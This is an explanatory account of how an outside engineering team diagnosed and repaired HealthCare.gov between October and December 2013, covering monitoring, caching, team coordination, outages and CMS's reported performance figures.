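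Enrollment rose to over 700 on the night of 7 October and 1,200 on the night of 14 October. At 1,200 a day, about 220,000 people would have selected a plan by the end of March, compared with the 5.4 million who eventually did. President Obama was meeting the responsible officials almost daily, but according to Brill, nobody in the room could tell him whether the site was working at that moment without opening a laptop and trying it. On 17 October his chief of staff, Denis McDonough, visited CMS and learned that only three in ten people could get on at all, and that other faults were likely to throw most of them off again. Eight days earlier, CCIIO staff had put the share getting in without a wait at 60 percent. Access may have worsened, or the two figures may have measured different things, and CMS had no shared monitoring that could settle the question.

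## How the outside team diagnosed the site and got authority to fix it, 16 to 23 October 2013

On the evening of 15 October, Obama questioned his advisers about the site for 90 minutes. The White House was already looking for help by then, although the New York Times traced the rescue effort to that meeting in *Inside the Race to Rescue a Health Care Site, and Obama* (2013). McDonough wanted what he called "independent eyes" on the project, and Todd Park, the US chief technology officer, had been phoning engineers since at least 11 October. Paul Smith, a software engineer Park called, recalls in *The 10 Year Anniversary of the HealthCare.gov Rescue* (2023) that outsiders could not start until the government shutdown ended on 17 October. The ad hoc team first visited CMS and the contractors the next day.

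### Recruitment by telephone

Park chose the first members with help from Greg Gershman and Ryan Panchadsaram, both technologists already working in government. Many of the recruits knew each other, or were known to the White House, through Obama's 2012 campaign. According to Brill, the White House political office put Park in touch with Gabriel Burt, the chief technology officer of Civis Analytics, a Chicago company founded by members of the campaign's data team. Mikey Dickerson, a site reliability engineer at Google who had taken leave in 2012 to help the campaign's website handle heavy traffic, was visiting Civis when Park phoned on 11 October. He and Burt began listing others who might help, and Burt recruited Smith, who had been deputy director of the Democratic National Committee's technology operation.

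Nobody went through a formal hiring process at this stage. Dickerson told a conference that he had dialed into a 5:30 a.m. call with the White House and looked Park up on Wikipedia while they talked, according to Nextgov's *Mikey Dickerson on failures and fixes* (2015). He agreed to come for a few days and stayed for nearly three months. On 16 October, Park reached Smith, who was in San Francisco raising money for a startup, and Smith was at the White House two days later. Smith warned that month in *healthcare.gov and ACA marketplace sites from the perspective of a software engineer* (2013) that support for the law would erode if enough people thought the sites were broken.

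Jeffrey Zients, the management consultant whom the White House had put in charge of the repair, also wanted opinions from Silicon Valley. At about six in the morning on 19 October he emailed John Doerr, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Doerr recommended his colleague Mike Abbott, who had led the repair of Twitter's technology when that site kept failing. Zients also recruited Marty Abbott, a consultant who had been chief technology officer of eBay.

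| Person | Position in October 2013 | Part in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Todd Park | US chief technology officer | Chose and led the team, full time from 17 October |
| Ryan Panchadsaram | Presidential Innovation Fellow, in a program that brought technologists into government | Helped find recruits; joined the tour of 18 October |
| Greg Gershman | Technologist in government | Helped find recruits; joined the tour |
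| Gabriel Burt | Chief technology officer, Civis Analytics | Arrived by 18 October |
| Brian Holcomb | Technologist outside government | Joined the tour |
| Paul Smith | Startup founder | Joined the tour |
| Mikey Dickerson | Site reliability engineer, Google | Joined the tour by telephone; flew in on 21 October |
| Mike Abbott | Partner, Kleiner Perkins | In the Washington area from 21 to 25 October |
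| Marty Abbott | Consultant | Took part by telephone |

Three of the first seven people on the team worked for the government, although *The HealthCare.gov rescue* describes the team as talent from outside government. That account comes from Ad Hoc, a company Gershman and Smith later founded and named after the team. The team members shared experience with busy websites. Recruiting through friends and former colleagues was quick, and somebody could vouch for each person, but it also drew heavily on people with political ties to the president. Brill thinks there would have been complaints of cronyism if the White House had used its campaign staff to run the launch itself.

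Park told the recruits to be discreet. They would gather information and reinforce the people already working on the site, without taking over from them.

### The tour of 18 October

The group met outside the West Wing at 7:15 on a Friday morning. McDonough asked whether they could fix the site, and Smith recalls that some blurted out "yes" before seeing any of it. They then set off in a van, and for part of the day Dickerson and others listened in through an iPhone that the passengers handed around.

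The team first went to HHS headquarters in Washington to meet Marilyn Tavenner, the CMS Administrator, and her staff. They learned about the site's main parts and how many contractors and eligibility rules it involved. But Tavenner's staff were administrators and health policy experts, and most of their figures described business results, such as the site's overall performance. At CMS headquarters near Baltimore, the site's managers explained where applicants were getting stuck and how hard it was to put changes on the live site. The engineers also first heard there about MarkLogic, a database none of them knew, which CMS had chosen over CGI Federal's objections.

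In the afternoon they reached the Exchange Operations Center, or XOC, in Columbia, Maryland, where QSSI, the contractor for the Hub and the account system, was based. The room held only a few contractors and CMS employees, but they worked directly on the site. They told the visitors about several problems:

- Programmers were not confident that they could change the code safely. A code generator had produced huge amounts of it, and each change required careful coordination between teams.
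- Staff did most of the testing by hand.
- A release needed a long overnight shutdown. Many releases failed, and undoing one took as long again.
- The core database had no schema, a formal description of what each record should contain.
- Adding servers was slow because staff had to do much of the work by hand.
- The team had no shared view of basic measurements such as processor load and memory use.

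These faults made one another worse. Engineers usually repair a running system by making a change, checking whether it helped, then trying another. At HealthCare.gov each attempt could take a night, and afterwards nobody could be sure whether it had worked. Smith wrote "No metrics!!" in his notebook. Dickerson later compared running the site this way to driving a bus with its windshield covered.

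Dickerson exaggerated a little when he said there was no monitoring. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the contractors' separate command centers had tools for tracking outages, response times and errors, though nobody had an overview of the whole site. According to Data Center Knowledge, a trade news site, Dickerson also said that 55 contractors worked on HealthCare.gov and none of them had the job of keeping it online.

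The last stop was CGI Federal's office in Herndon, Virginia. The company's managers and engineers were tired and on edge, and they questioned the visitors as much as the visitors questioned them. Smith and the others talked about the technical problems they had heard of, partly to prove that they were engineers, and said they had not come to assign blame. Then they asked what was wrong with the site and how CGI Federal knew. Neither the company nor CMS could show them which component was failing under load.

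Smith and Brill disagree about where Burt was that day. Smith lists him in the group outside the West Wing, while Brill writes that he woke at a hotel in Columbia and was at QSSI's headquarters by the afternoon. Brill published within five months and had interviewed Burt, while Smith wrote ten years later but had his notes and photographs. In *Rescuing HealthCare.gov*, Smith calls Brill's article the best step-by-step account so far, so he doesn't seem to think its errors are serious.

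### The first measurements

Late that evening the visitors asked whether they could install New Relic, a commercial tool for monitoring software performance. It runs a small program, called an agent, on each server beside the application. The agent times every request, records the ones that fail, and sends the results to a central service, which graphs how quickly the site is responding and which operations take the most time.

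CMS would normally have installed the monitoring agent through a release. The visitors suggested connecting directly to some of the servers instead, to get measurements almost immediately. They learned by phone that CMS already owned some New Relic licenses. According to Smith, there was some hesitation about making an exception to the release process, and then a CMS leader in the room nodded. A small group installed the agent on the "red shard", a subset of the site's servers. Within moments, a screen in the conference room displayed the error rate, requests per minute and latency, the time a request takes to get a response. Latency was spiking even though it was nearly midnight.

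The exception carried little risk because the agent observed the application without changing its behavior, and any trouble it caused would have directly affected only the red shard. The benefit was large because the engineers could now compare technical measurements with CMS's figures on where applicants gave up, and decide what to fix first.

Brill instead writes that the meetings ended at about 7 p.m. and that Burt and the others then spent about five hours "coding and putting up a dashboard". He does not mention New Relic. *How the Fix Transformed the Way Government Manages IT* (Novak, 2015) supports Smith's account that the team used New Relic. Novak writes that the company's chief executive received an email with the subject line "WH needs help", followed by a call from the White House's technical team. She worked for New Relic, which had an interest in claiming a part in the rescue,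 but her story fits Smith's. Brill's five hours may also be right, since installing an agent takes minutes but getting permission and arranging a useful display could take an evening. Brill and Smith both say the team finished at around two in the morning.

CMS had the licenses before the outside team arrived. Neither money nor technology had kept it from measuring the site.

### Why pages took eight seconds, and how caching helped

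Dickerson and Mike Abbott joined the others in the following days. After studying the dashboard, the group thought the database was the best place to start. The software was overloading it with queries, sometimes sending over 100 where one or two would have done, so the site could handle very few people. People interviewed by The New York Times said as few as 500 simultaneous users could cripple it.

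If each query took 20 milliseconds (an invented figure) and the software sent 100 of them one after another, the applicant would wait two seconds for the queries alone. Each query also occupies one of a limited number of database connections until it finishes, so other applicants have to wait for a free one. Marty Abbott told Brill that if any one thing slowed down, everything would.

One solution is to rewrite the code so that it sends fewer queries, but this takes time, and at HealthCare.gov every change to the code was risky. A quicker solution is a cache, a store of frequently used data that sits between the application and the database. It works as follows:

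1. When the application needs some information, it looks in the cache first.
2. If the information is there, the application uses that copy and does not query the database at all.
3. If not, the application queries the database and keeps a copy of the answer in the cache for the next request.
4. After a set time, or when the original changes, the system discards the copy and fetches a new one.

Caching helps most with information that many people need and that rarely changes, such as the description of an insurance plan. It helps less with an applicant's income or eligibility, which must be up to date and which nobody else needs to see. Large shopping sites routinely cache data, and Brill describes the lack of caching on HealthCare.gov as an obvious mistake.

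The team began caching almost at once. On the evening of 22 October, the average time to load a page fell from eight seconds to two.

A simple model from queueing theory shows how a modest change could have had such a large effect. Let *S* be the time the database needs for one query when it is idle, and *u* the share of its capacity in use. If queries arrive at random and one server handles them in turn, the average time for a query, including the wait, is

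*T* = *S*/(1 − *u*).

A query takes 20*S* on average at 95 percent of capacity and 5*S* at 80 percent. In this example, removing about one query in six cuts the delay to a quarter, the same reduction as on 22 October. The percentages are invented, and a real database with many connections is more complicated, but the model shows why a heavily loaded system can recover quickly when some of the load disappears.

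In the same example, an increase in traffic of less than a fifth would bring the database back to 95 percent and restore the old delay. Traffic to HealthCare.gov had collapsed by mid-October, so an improvement measured that week did not guarantee that the site would cope when people came back. The eight and two seconds are also the team's own figures from a single evening, when lower traffic may have contributed to the improvement. The engineers were still encouraged, because they had found a cause, made a change and seen the result within four days of their first measurements.

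Dickerson later said that the repair "was not a hard engineering problem" and that anyone in his technically trained audience could have done it. EnterpriseTech's *The Hyperscale Lessons Of Healthcare.gov* (2014), which relied on MarkLogic's account, also doubted in hindsight that the job had needed a brilliant technician. MarkLogic had a reason to play down the faults around its database, but caching supports the point, because it was a standard remedy once someone had looked at the measurements.

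### Repair or rebuild

Until 23 October, the White House had not decided whether to keep the site. The first weekend after the launch, someone had suggested taking it down for repairs. Park consulted the engineers in Herndon and advised against it, because they could find the faults only while the site was running. According to The New York Times, officials also briefly considered scrapping the system but concluded that they could fix it. But Brill reports that on 17 October Obama was still considering starting again, and that McDonough was assigned to find out whether the site could be saved.

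One of the recruits thought a new site might take six to nine months. If work had started in mid-October, the site would have opened between mid-April and mid-July 2014, after open enrollment ended on 31 March. Paper applications could not fill the gap, because staff had to type them into the same system. Rebuilding would therefore have meant giving up most of the first year's enrollment in the states that relied on the federal site, unless Congress or HHS changed the dates.

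Trying to repair the site also risked spending weeks on code that nobody could save. Mike Abbott first wanted to know whether the people who had built the site would accept outside help. He told Brill that if they would not, writing a new system would be simpler than trying to understand the old one. Brooks had reached a similar conclusion from projects that companies handed to new teams.

Abbott found the staff eager to cooperate. Another member of the team told Brill that the engineers at QSSI and CGI Federal were embarrassed and wanted to fix the site, and that their bosses were glad to let others take over. CGI Federal's managers told the HHS Office of Inspector General much the same about their staff. All of them spoke after the rescue had succeeded, which may have made them remember more good will than there was. But on the night of 18 October, many CGI Federal and CMS people stayed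 until midnight to help install the monitoring, despite rumors that CGI Federal was about to lose its contract.

Mike Abbott's second test was whether the technical problems were beyond repair, and he saw none that were. He found parts of the software that weren't designed to communicate with each other. He also criticized CMS for opening the site to everyone at once instead of starting with one state and adding others as it corrected the faults. Marty Abbott was harsher about the design, which he thought could not have handled large numbers of users. Still, the improvement from caching suggested that the team could raise the site's capacity enough without rebuilding it.

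The HHS Office of Inspector General says that CMS leaders, in consultation with the ad hoc team, decided to correct and streamline the existing code rather than start over. They cited the time a rebuild would take and the staff's willingness to work with the outsiders. As a hedge, CMS also hired separate groups of developers to begin replacements for the account system, the application and the plan-comparison tool while the repairs went on.

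### The promise of 30 November

On 23 October, the day after the caching result, Dickerson and the team told Zients and Park they could repair the site by the end of November, so that "the vast majority" of visitors could enroll. That afternoon Zients and McDonough took the plan to Obama, who questioned them about the date and approved it. Zients announced it on 25 October.

Coverage had to begin on 1 January 2014, and people who wanted it by then had to enroll by 15 December, a deadline that CMS later extended. If the site worked by 30 November, they would have only about two weeks to sign up. Park had told the recruits that the goal was to enroll 7 million people by the end of March. Dickerson told the White House that he could make the site good enough to enroll 4 million, but that he would have to stay to see it through.

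Dickerson told Brill he was never worried, because "It's just a website." CMS officials had been confident in September and were wrong, but Dickerson had better grounds, since he could see how the site was performing and had watched one repair work. Still, a few days of data could not reveal every fault hidden by the visible ones, and the team had no control over the data center that hosted the site.

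The promise was also hard to check. Zients repeated through November that the site would "function smoothly for the vast majority of users", but The New York Times noted that he was always unclear about how he would measure this. CMS leaders at the XOC told the HHS Office of Inspector General that nobody had asked them whether the date was technically reasonable, and that HHS informed them only after the decision. One HHS official later thought the date had seemed ambitious. The White House had asked engineers this time, unlike before the launch, but it again left out some of the people who had to meet the deadline.

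### Authority without rank

Park was a senior official, but he told Brill that the chief technology officer helps set policy and does not get involved in specific programs. The White House's health policy director had also kept him out of the planning meetings for the site. The outside engineers had no government rank, so they depended on other people to turn their advice into orders.

Zients connected the outside team to the president. As McDonough and Kathleen Sebelius, the HHS Secretary, drove back from visiting CMS that week, McDonough suggested putting Zients in charge of fixing the site. She agreed before they reached the White House, and he had the job within 24 hours. HHS announced his role on 22 October. In MPR News' *Builders of Obama's health website saw red flags* (2013), the White House press secretary described it as a short-term assignment at HHS before Zients became director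 of the National Economic Council on 1 January. Zients was not an engineer, but he could add resources and he reported to the White House, so a manager who refused a request from the team could expect to hear from him.

Only Mike and Marty Abbott worked as unpaid volunteers, although the abstract of Dickerson's talk *How Silicon Valley's SREs Saved Healthcare.gov* (2014) refers to engineers who came to "volunteer their skills". Burt, Dickerson and the others who stayed had also offered to work unpaid, but they learned that government rules did not let them volunteer for a sustained period, so they became hourly workers for QSSI. The Washington Examiner (2017), in a story evidently written during the repairs, describes Dickerson as technically a QSSI subcontractor. He says he earned "a fraction" of his Google pay. His invoice for the nine weeks to 31 December averaged 17.5 hours a day, or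 about 1,100 hours if he worked every day.

So the person leading the technical work was formally a temporary worker at one of the contractors he had come to help. He could not give CGI Federal orders, and only a CMS contracting officer could change its contract. The monitoring on the red shard went ahead because a CMS leader approved it on the spot. In practice, the engineers had direct authority as long as CMS agreed with them and the White House supported them, but they never had it in law.

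Zients concluded that a single company had to be in charge of the other contractors, and Tavenner gave QSSI the job on 24 October, which partly solved the coordination problem. Andrew Slavitt, an executive at QSSI's parent company, had found that people looked busy, but that it was hard to tell what they were working on or how it fit together. This may explain why Dickerson and Mike Abbott complained of a lack of urgency among staff whom Smith found exhausted. The staff were working hard, but no one was directing them toward the most important faults.

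CMS (2013) called QSSI its "General Contractor and Systems Integrator" and said it coordinated all activity with CMS and the other contractors. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes a weaker role, in which QSSI advised CMS and helped it coordinate technical tasks. Either way, CMS still held the contracts. QSSI was also an interested party, because it had built EIDM, which had blocked most applicants in the first days, and it belonged to UnitedHealth Group, one of the country's largest insurers. The White House chose QSSI because its part of the site had generally worked better than CGI Federal's.

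On 20 October HHS announced that it had brought in the "best and brightest", as SiliconANGLE's *ObamaCare 911* (2013) reported, and the next day Obama announced a "tech surge" in the Rose Garden. The surge centered on only about half a dozen people on leave from technology companies. According to The New York Times, the contractors were grateful to Zients for bringing order but regarded the announcement as mostly public relations. One person on the project said that "surge was probably an overstatement."

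The White House, HHS, CMS, QSSI and the ad hoc team all took part in decisions, which could easily have led to new disputes over who was in charge. But everyone involved whom the HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed said the arrangement was productive, with few if any delegation problems. On 24 October, the day QSSI became systems integrator, Dickerson held the first of the twice-daily stand-up meetings used to organize the repair.

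## How the site was repaired, 24 October to 24 December 2013

Dickerson held the stand-ups at the XOC, a 4,000-square-foot room that QSSI rented in an office park in Columbia, Maryland. In late October CMS and its contractors began moving operations there from the Herndon command center and other sites, so that the people responsible for different parts of HealthCare.gov could look at the same screens. Slavitt, who ran QSSI's team, made every contractor keep representatives there around the clock and share information with the others, according to i360Gov's summary of a Government Technology article. Smith (2023) recalls the room becoming so busy that it eventually needed a scheme to keep people out.

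### A working day

The team held stand-up meetings at 10:00 and 18:30, seven days a week. According to Data Center Knowledge, Dickerson later told a conference that about 100 people from the contractors took part. He asked what was wrong that day, and the group worked out who could fix it. The engineers then worked through the punch list, a running list of faults to repair, and reported back in the evening. A meeting usually lasted about 45 minutes. A telephone line stayed open 24 hours a day, so an engineer in Columbia could immediately speak to colleagues at other locations.

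Dickerson posted three rules on a wall outside the control center, which Brill reproduces:

1. The war room and the meetings are for solving problems. People who want to shift blame can do it elsewhere.
2. Those who know most about an issue should do the talking, whatever their rank. Anyone who has to sit by while managers talk over them with less accurate information should tell Dickerson.
3. The group should concentrate on the most urgent issues, such as those that will hurt the site in the next 24 to 48 hours.

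The second rule addressed a weakness from before the launch, when technical findings often did not reach the officials who needed them. The first rule helped only if people believed it. In mid-November an engineer called out from the back of the room that he had probably caused a brief outage, and Dickerson demanded a round of applause for him. The admission meant the others did not have to search for the cause, and anyone who heard the applause had less reason to hide the next mistake.

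A team that follows the third rule and works only on the next two days won't prepare for a surge of visitors six weeks away. A separate group in an office near Dulles Airport in Virginia therefore dealt with longer-term issues, above all whether the site could handle heavy traffic in December.

If 100 people attended two 45-minute meetings a day, they spent 150 person-hours on them, or about 9 percent of their time if they worked 16-hour days. But a group of 100 has 4,950 possible pairs, by Brooks's formula, and nobody could have kept up with even a small share of them. At the stand-up, each person could raise a problem once, in front of everyone, and then talk only to the few people who could help.

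### Work without badges

The technical staff formed two groups, one to improve capacity and speed and one to fix defects in the code. Managers assigned jobs by skill and availability, regardless of whether someone worked for CMS or a contractor. CMS called this a "badgeless" culture. The HHS Office of Inspector General considers it a main reason for the recovery, a judgment that relies heavily on interviews with people who were there.

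The practice suited the site because its faults often lay between two companies' systems. In Columbia, one engineer could trace such a fault through both, with help from whoever had written the code.

Policy staff worked there too. An error message could mean that the software had failed or that it had correctly applied a rule the applicant didn't understand. A member of the ad hoc team told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the policy staff worked out what the code was supposed to do in such cases. The call centers also passed on callers' problems, which technical monitoring could miss.

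Staff worked together regardless of employer, but the contracts did not change. CGI Federal's cost-plus contract had given it little financial reason to avoid defects before the launch, but the same terms probably made work easier to share out afterwards. A contractor on a fixed price would have had reason to refuse jobs outside its own part of the site.

### Two outages at the data center

The stand-ups had been going for less than three days when the whole site went down, at 1:20 a.m. on Sunday, 27 October. A switch had failed during maintenance at a data center. At 4 p.m. on 29 October the site went down again because a data-storage unit malfunctioned. Brill reports that the first outage lasted 37 hours and the second 40. The HHS Office of Inspector General gives 24 and 36 hours and attributes both outages to equipment run by Terremark, the hosting contractor. Neither source explains how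 it measured the outages, so they may disagree about when the site was usable again.

The site was still down on 30 October, when Sebelius testified to a House subcommittee and Republican members held up tablets and phones showing the outage. The engineers could do little without a running site to test their changes on. Burt told Brill that the outages were "totally demoralizing."

In EnterpriseTech, Jon Bakke, a senior vice president at MarkLogic, described a long list of faults at the data center. He said that Terremark had used three different storage units, although standard practice is to use identical ones, and that MarkLogic's database ran on virtual machines with two different versions of the underlying software. He also said that Terremark had limited the network to a quarter of its rated speed, and that CGI Federal had to run tests during the day on the same system the public was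 using. MarkLogic had an interest in blaming another company's equipment, but the HHS Office of Inspector General also found that a shortage of computing and storage capacity held the developers back until mid-November, when Terremark had added enough for the work to speed up.

CMS responded by hiring three companies to run data centers and dividing the site's data functions among them, so that a single failure would do less damage. Until this was done, the repair depended on equipment that neither Dickerson nor QSSI controlled.

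### The enrollment-ID generator

Everyone who tried to enroll needed a unique identifier, which the site created and the insurer later used. By early November the ID generator was taking too long to create each one, and nobody had been able to fix it. On the afternoon of 6 November it became so overloaded that the site was effectively down.

Brill does not describe the fault in detail, but ID generators often cause this kind of trouble because they are hard to duplicate. Any number of servers can display the same page at once, but two generators that don't coordinate could give two people the same number. If a single generator needed half a second for each identifier (an invented figure), it could serve only 7,200 people an hour, however many web servers the site had. Anyone beyond that number would have to wait, and might meanwhile hold on to connections that other users need.

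Smith had known HealthCare.gov for less than three weeks, but he recognized the problem, which he told Brill was "in basically everything I've ever worked on before". He wrote a patch with the site's developers, who knew the surrounding code.

The patch made the generator faster, but a few days later the team learned that the new identifiers had the wrong number of digits for the insurers' systems. Smith could not have known from his work on other websites what format insurers needed. The team removed the patch and went back to the old generator, which effectively shut the site down again on 20 November. Smith and the others quickly designed a second patch with the right number of digits and put it on the live site without testing it, and it worked.

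Skipping the tests was a reasonable risk because the site was already down, and a bad patch could hardly have made it less available. The greater danger was that a patch would appear to work but damage the enrollment records, as the first one had threatened to do. The team knew about the digits by then but could not be sure there were no other hidden requirements. One of its two patches to the same component had a serious flaw, so the hot fix's success is weak evidence that untested repairs are safe.

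### More releases and new hardware

Park told Brill that the team went from three or four releases in October to 25 in November. An engineer whose repair didn't work might have waited a week for another chance in October, but usually waited about a day in November, so the team could try more repairs and learn from each one sooner.

CMS's *HealthCare.gov Progress and Performance Report* (2013), published on 1 December, charts the total number of software fixes. The total had reached about 100 by 2 November and hardly changed over the next week, when the ID generator failed. The team then made about 350 more by the end of the month, an average of 14 or more per release if all of them went out in November's releases. Zients said that workers made 50 of the fixes on the last Saturday night, according to California Healthline's *White House*. The count is a poor measure of the fixes' importance,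 because correcting one confusing message counts as much as repairing the ID generator.

The team worked through the Thanksgiving weekend and ate its holiday dinner at Park's house between releases. Dozens of items were still on the punch list. For example, people sometimes could not go back a page, and comparing plans was too slow.

Meanwhile CMS and its contractors upgraded the hardware. CMS reported four main improvements:

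| Part of the site | Upgrade | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Registration database | Dedicated hardware | 4 times the throughput |
| Core database | 12 servers and better storage | 3 times the throughput |
| Website | Twice the computing capacity for the application | 2 times the capacity |
| Network | Larger firewall | 5 times the throughput |

These gains don't multiply, because an applicant's request passes through all four parts and the one with the least spare capacity limits the whole site. One upgrade, on 29 November, roughly doubled the site's capacity, according to Benton's *Healthcare.gov now works for 80 percent of users after 400 fixes*. A similar doubling just before the launch had not kept the site working, but by late November caching and other fixes had improved the software too.

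Zients told Brill that engineers don't normally change hardware and software at the same time, because if something breaks they can't tell which change caused it. "But we were in a position where we had to take chances," he said. For the same reason, nobody can calculate how much of the improvement came from better code and how much from more computers. Bakke told EnterpriseTech that MarkLogic's staff removed unnecessary layers of Java code and cut page response times from about 1.5 seconds to less than a third of a second. That may be true, but other people were changing the site in the same weeks.

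### Why Zients could not buy more speed

Zients could add resources freely, and he had to report progress to the president. Dickerson told Brill that Zients asked every day whether the team would make the deadline. Dickerson always answered that the engineers were already working as fast as they could, and would do so whatever the date. Brill adds that ten people can't finish in one day what takes one coder ten days.

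Brooks's equation shows why. Suppose, using invented figures, that a coder who already knows the system could make a repair in 10 days. Ten newcomers could divide the work into one day each, but if each also needs three days of training and every pair needs half a person-day of coordination, the repair takes 1 + 3 + 2.25 = 6.25 days. They would use 62.5 person-days of labor to finish less than four days sooner. Someone who knows the system would also have to train them, and the calculation assumes that ten people can divide the repair. They probably could not have divided a small, urgent patch such as the one for the ID generator.

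Longer hours added labor without adding new people to train. Smith describes 16-hour days, seven days a week. That is 112 hours a week, nearly as much as three people working 40 hours each. But tired people make mistakes, and Brill reports that team members sometimes slept only five or ten hours over three or four days.

The outside team grew a few people at a time, and most newcomers brought knowledge that the project lacked. By 31 October engineers from Oracle and Red Hat were helping, according to Medical Xpress' *Oracle helping to fix Obama's healthcare site* (2013). These engineers already knew products that the site depended on, because the account system used Oracle's database and MarkLogic's database ran on Red Hat's operating system. MarkLogic increased its staff on the project from about six to about 35. Bakke said that his company had trained 60 to 70 CGI Federal employees in earlier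 years, but that none of them still worked for the contractor at launch.

Jason Huggins joined during November and December, according to the abstract of a talk he later gave (*Jason Huggins*). He had created Selenium, which tests websites by operating a browser automatically, and HealthCare.gov's staff had been testing mostly by hand. Jini Kim, who had worked at Google before starting a company that analyzed health care data, arrived on 21 November to help the group near Dulles reduce the error rate. More of Dickerson's recruits came in December, some for a few weeks and others until enrollment closed in March. He had worked with most of the later recruits at Google, so they did not have to learn one another's methods.

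The full repair effort was much larger than this team. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that most of the additional staff from CMS, the contractors and private companies arrived within three weeks of the launch. Many therefore came before the first stand-up, when nobody was coordinating the work. The small additions to Dickerson's team can't explain how this larger group became productive. The larger group had more time to learn the system than the August newcomers had before the launch, and from late October it had shared measurements and someone to assign the work.

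### The figures of 1 December

Zients had promised that the site would work for the "vast majority" of users by the end of November. CMS's progress report, published on 1 December, concluded that it had met the goal. Officials also briefed reporters that weekend, and their figures did not always match. An Associated Press story, ThinkAdvisor's *CMS* (2013), covered the agency's press call. KFF Health News' *Administration Gives Thumbs Up To Website Fixes And Upgrades* quoted The Washington Post's account of what Zients said. On 6 December, Bataille (2013), CMS's communications director, published figures for the week after the deadline.

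| Measure | Earlier figure | Around 1 December | Conflicting or later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 42.9% in the week of 2 November (CMS) | 95.1% in the week of 30 November (CMS) | The 43% refers to October (KFF Health News, quoting the Post) |
| Error rate | Over 6% in October (CMS) | About 0.75% (CMS) | 0.5% (Brill); 0.77% in the first week of December (Bataille) |
| Average response time | 8 seconds in late October (CMS) | Under 1 second (CMS) | None |
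| Concurrent users the site could support | "Maybe a few thousand" in October (Brill) | 50,000 (CMS) | More than 35,000 (HHS Office of Inspector General) |
| Share able to complete an application | About 35% a few weeks earlier (ThinkAdvisor) | About 80% (ThinkAdvisor) | 30% five weeks earlier (Benton) |

Almost all these figures came from CMS or the White House, which both had a strong incentive to present the repair as a success. Still, the figures were detailed enough to check against one another.

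CMS reported weekly uptime of 42.9, 71.9, 93.3, 92.4 and 95.1 percent. The dates on its chart are all Saturdays, so the first week probably ran from 27 October to 2 November. At 42.9 percent, the site was down for about 96 hours that week. The two data-center outages, both caused by equipment failures, account for 77 of those hours by Brill's count and 60 by the HHS Office of Inspector General's, or about 60 to 80 percent of the downtime. Part of the later improvement therefore came from not having another such week. But that week was not wholly exceptional, since the administration estimated that the site had been down 60 percent of the time in some other weeks of October.

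Even 95.1 percent uptime meant about eight hours of failure a week, compared with ten minutes for a service that meets a 99.9 percent target. The CMS report did not define uptime, so overnight maintenance may or may not have counted as failure. Bakke told EnterpriseTech that the FFM had been working more than 99 percent of the time since late November, but that the account system had gone down 60 to 70 times in six months. MarkLogic competes with Oracle, whose database the account system used, but both claims could be true. The site could be no more reliable than its least reliable essential part.

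A small error rate matters more than it seems to, because an applicant has to get through many pages. A fact sheet from CMS (2013) defines the rate per page. If *p* is the chance that any one click fails and errors are independent, the chance of getting through *k* clicks without one is

(1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Error rate | Chance of 30 clicks without an error | Chance of 72 clicks without an error |
|---|---|---|
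| 6% | 16% | 1% |
| 0.75% | 80% | 58% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 70% |

Reducing the error rate from 6 percent to 0.5 percent raises the chance of completing a 30-click application without an error from about one in six to about six in seven. The difference between CMS's 0.75 percent and Brill's 0.5 percent would have been noticeable to someone filling out all 72 pages of the longest application. Brill may have used a single day's reading, while CMS gave weekly averages.

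Real errors are not independent. Many users hit errors at once when a database slows down, while those who come at a quiet hour may see none. People can also often reload a page that failed. These effects may explain why officials said 30 to 35 percent of people could get through the site before the main repairs, when the formula gives only 16 percent for 30 clicks. At the later error rate, the formula gives 80 percent, which matches the share CMS reported for 1 December, probably by coincidence.

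Officials ended up defining the "vast majority" as 80 percent. The Senate Republican Policy Committee (2013) objected that a 20 percent failure rate was not satisfactory. CMS's figure also covered only people who had the right documents, so the share of all visitors who could finish may have been lower. Since Zients had not said in October how he would measure success, the administration could choose the measure once it knew the result.

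CMS estimated that the site could handle at least 800,000 visits a day, based on the 50,000 concurrent users and an average visit of 20 to 30 minutes. With half-hour visits, a full site would serve 100,000 people an hour and reach that total in eight hours, so the estimate allows for lower traffic at night.

The following week's traffic was a better test of the site than a calculation. From midnight on Sunday until noon on Friday the site had more than 3.7 million visitors, Bataille reported, or about 670,000 a day, with no unscheduled downtime. This was close to its target, but the site coped only by making some people wait, and CMS used its queuing system twice, including on Monday morning.

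An applicant could get through every page of the site without trouble and still have a faulty record at the insurer. Officials estimated that about one in four enrollment files sent to insurers in October and November contained errors, and about one in ten by early December (Adams, 2013, *Exchange Enrollment Data Improves, but Errors Remain*). They had checked only a sample and called the figures very preliminary.

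### The load of 23 December

CMS had extended the deadline for coverage starting on 1 January from 15 to 23 December, and then by one more day. Park told Brill that by 9 a.m. on Monday the 23rd, traffic had already reached the peak of a busy December day, and that it doubled in the next two hours. It rose to 65,000 simultaneous users and later peaked at 83,000. Brill reports that 129,000 people enrolled that day, more than 100 times the 1,200 or so on the night of 14 October, and another 93,000 on Christmas Eve.

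The HHS Office of Inspector General gives a lower traffic figure, 49,156 concurrent users on the final day, 24 December. Brill's 83,000 is for the day before, but he describes traffic on the 24th as higher than on any day before the 23rd, so the figures are hard to reconcile if both count the same thing. CMS still used the waiting room when the site was full, and the inspector general reproduces a waiting-room message from 23 December, so the queue was in use that day. Visitors held there could ask to be emailed when there was space, or apply through the call center. Brill's number may include people in the queue, while the inspector general's may cover only those CMS had let in. The inspector general's count is just below the 50,000 limit, which would fit this explanation, though neither source confirms it.

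By 28 December about 1.2 million people had selected a plan through HealthCare.gov, compared with 26,794 in all of October. Smith left early on Christmas Eve to see his wife and daughter. Dickerson stayed on after Christmas to help organize a rotation of "pit bosses" to run the operations center, and returned to Google on 5 January.

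## What the rescue left undone and who finished it, January 2014 to February 2015

More than three quarters of the 5.4 million people who chose a plan through HealthCare.gov in the first enrollment period did so after 28 December 2013. The site mostly handled the load, although a failure of the account system in March kept new visitors in the online waiting room for up to 45 minutes. But Zients had promised only that people would be able to use the website, and some of the work that followed an application still lacked working software.

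### What "fixed" did not cover

An application had an inconsistency when the marketplace could not match something the applicant had declared, such as income, citizenship or a Social Security number, with government records. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, CMS reported about 2.9 million inconsistencies as of February 2014 and could not resolve 2.6 million of them. The eligibility system had no function for resolving them, so CMS stored the documents that applicants sent in until one was added. Many of the mismatches may have come from typing errors or outdated records, but until someone checked, nobody knew how many applicants had received financial help they did not qualify for.

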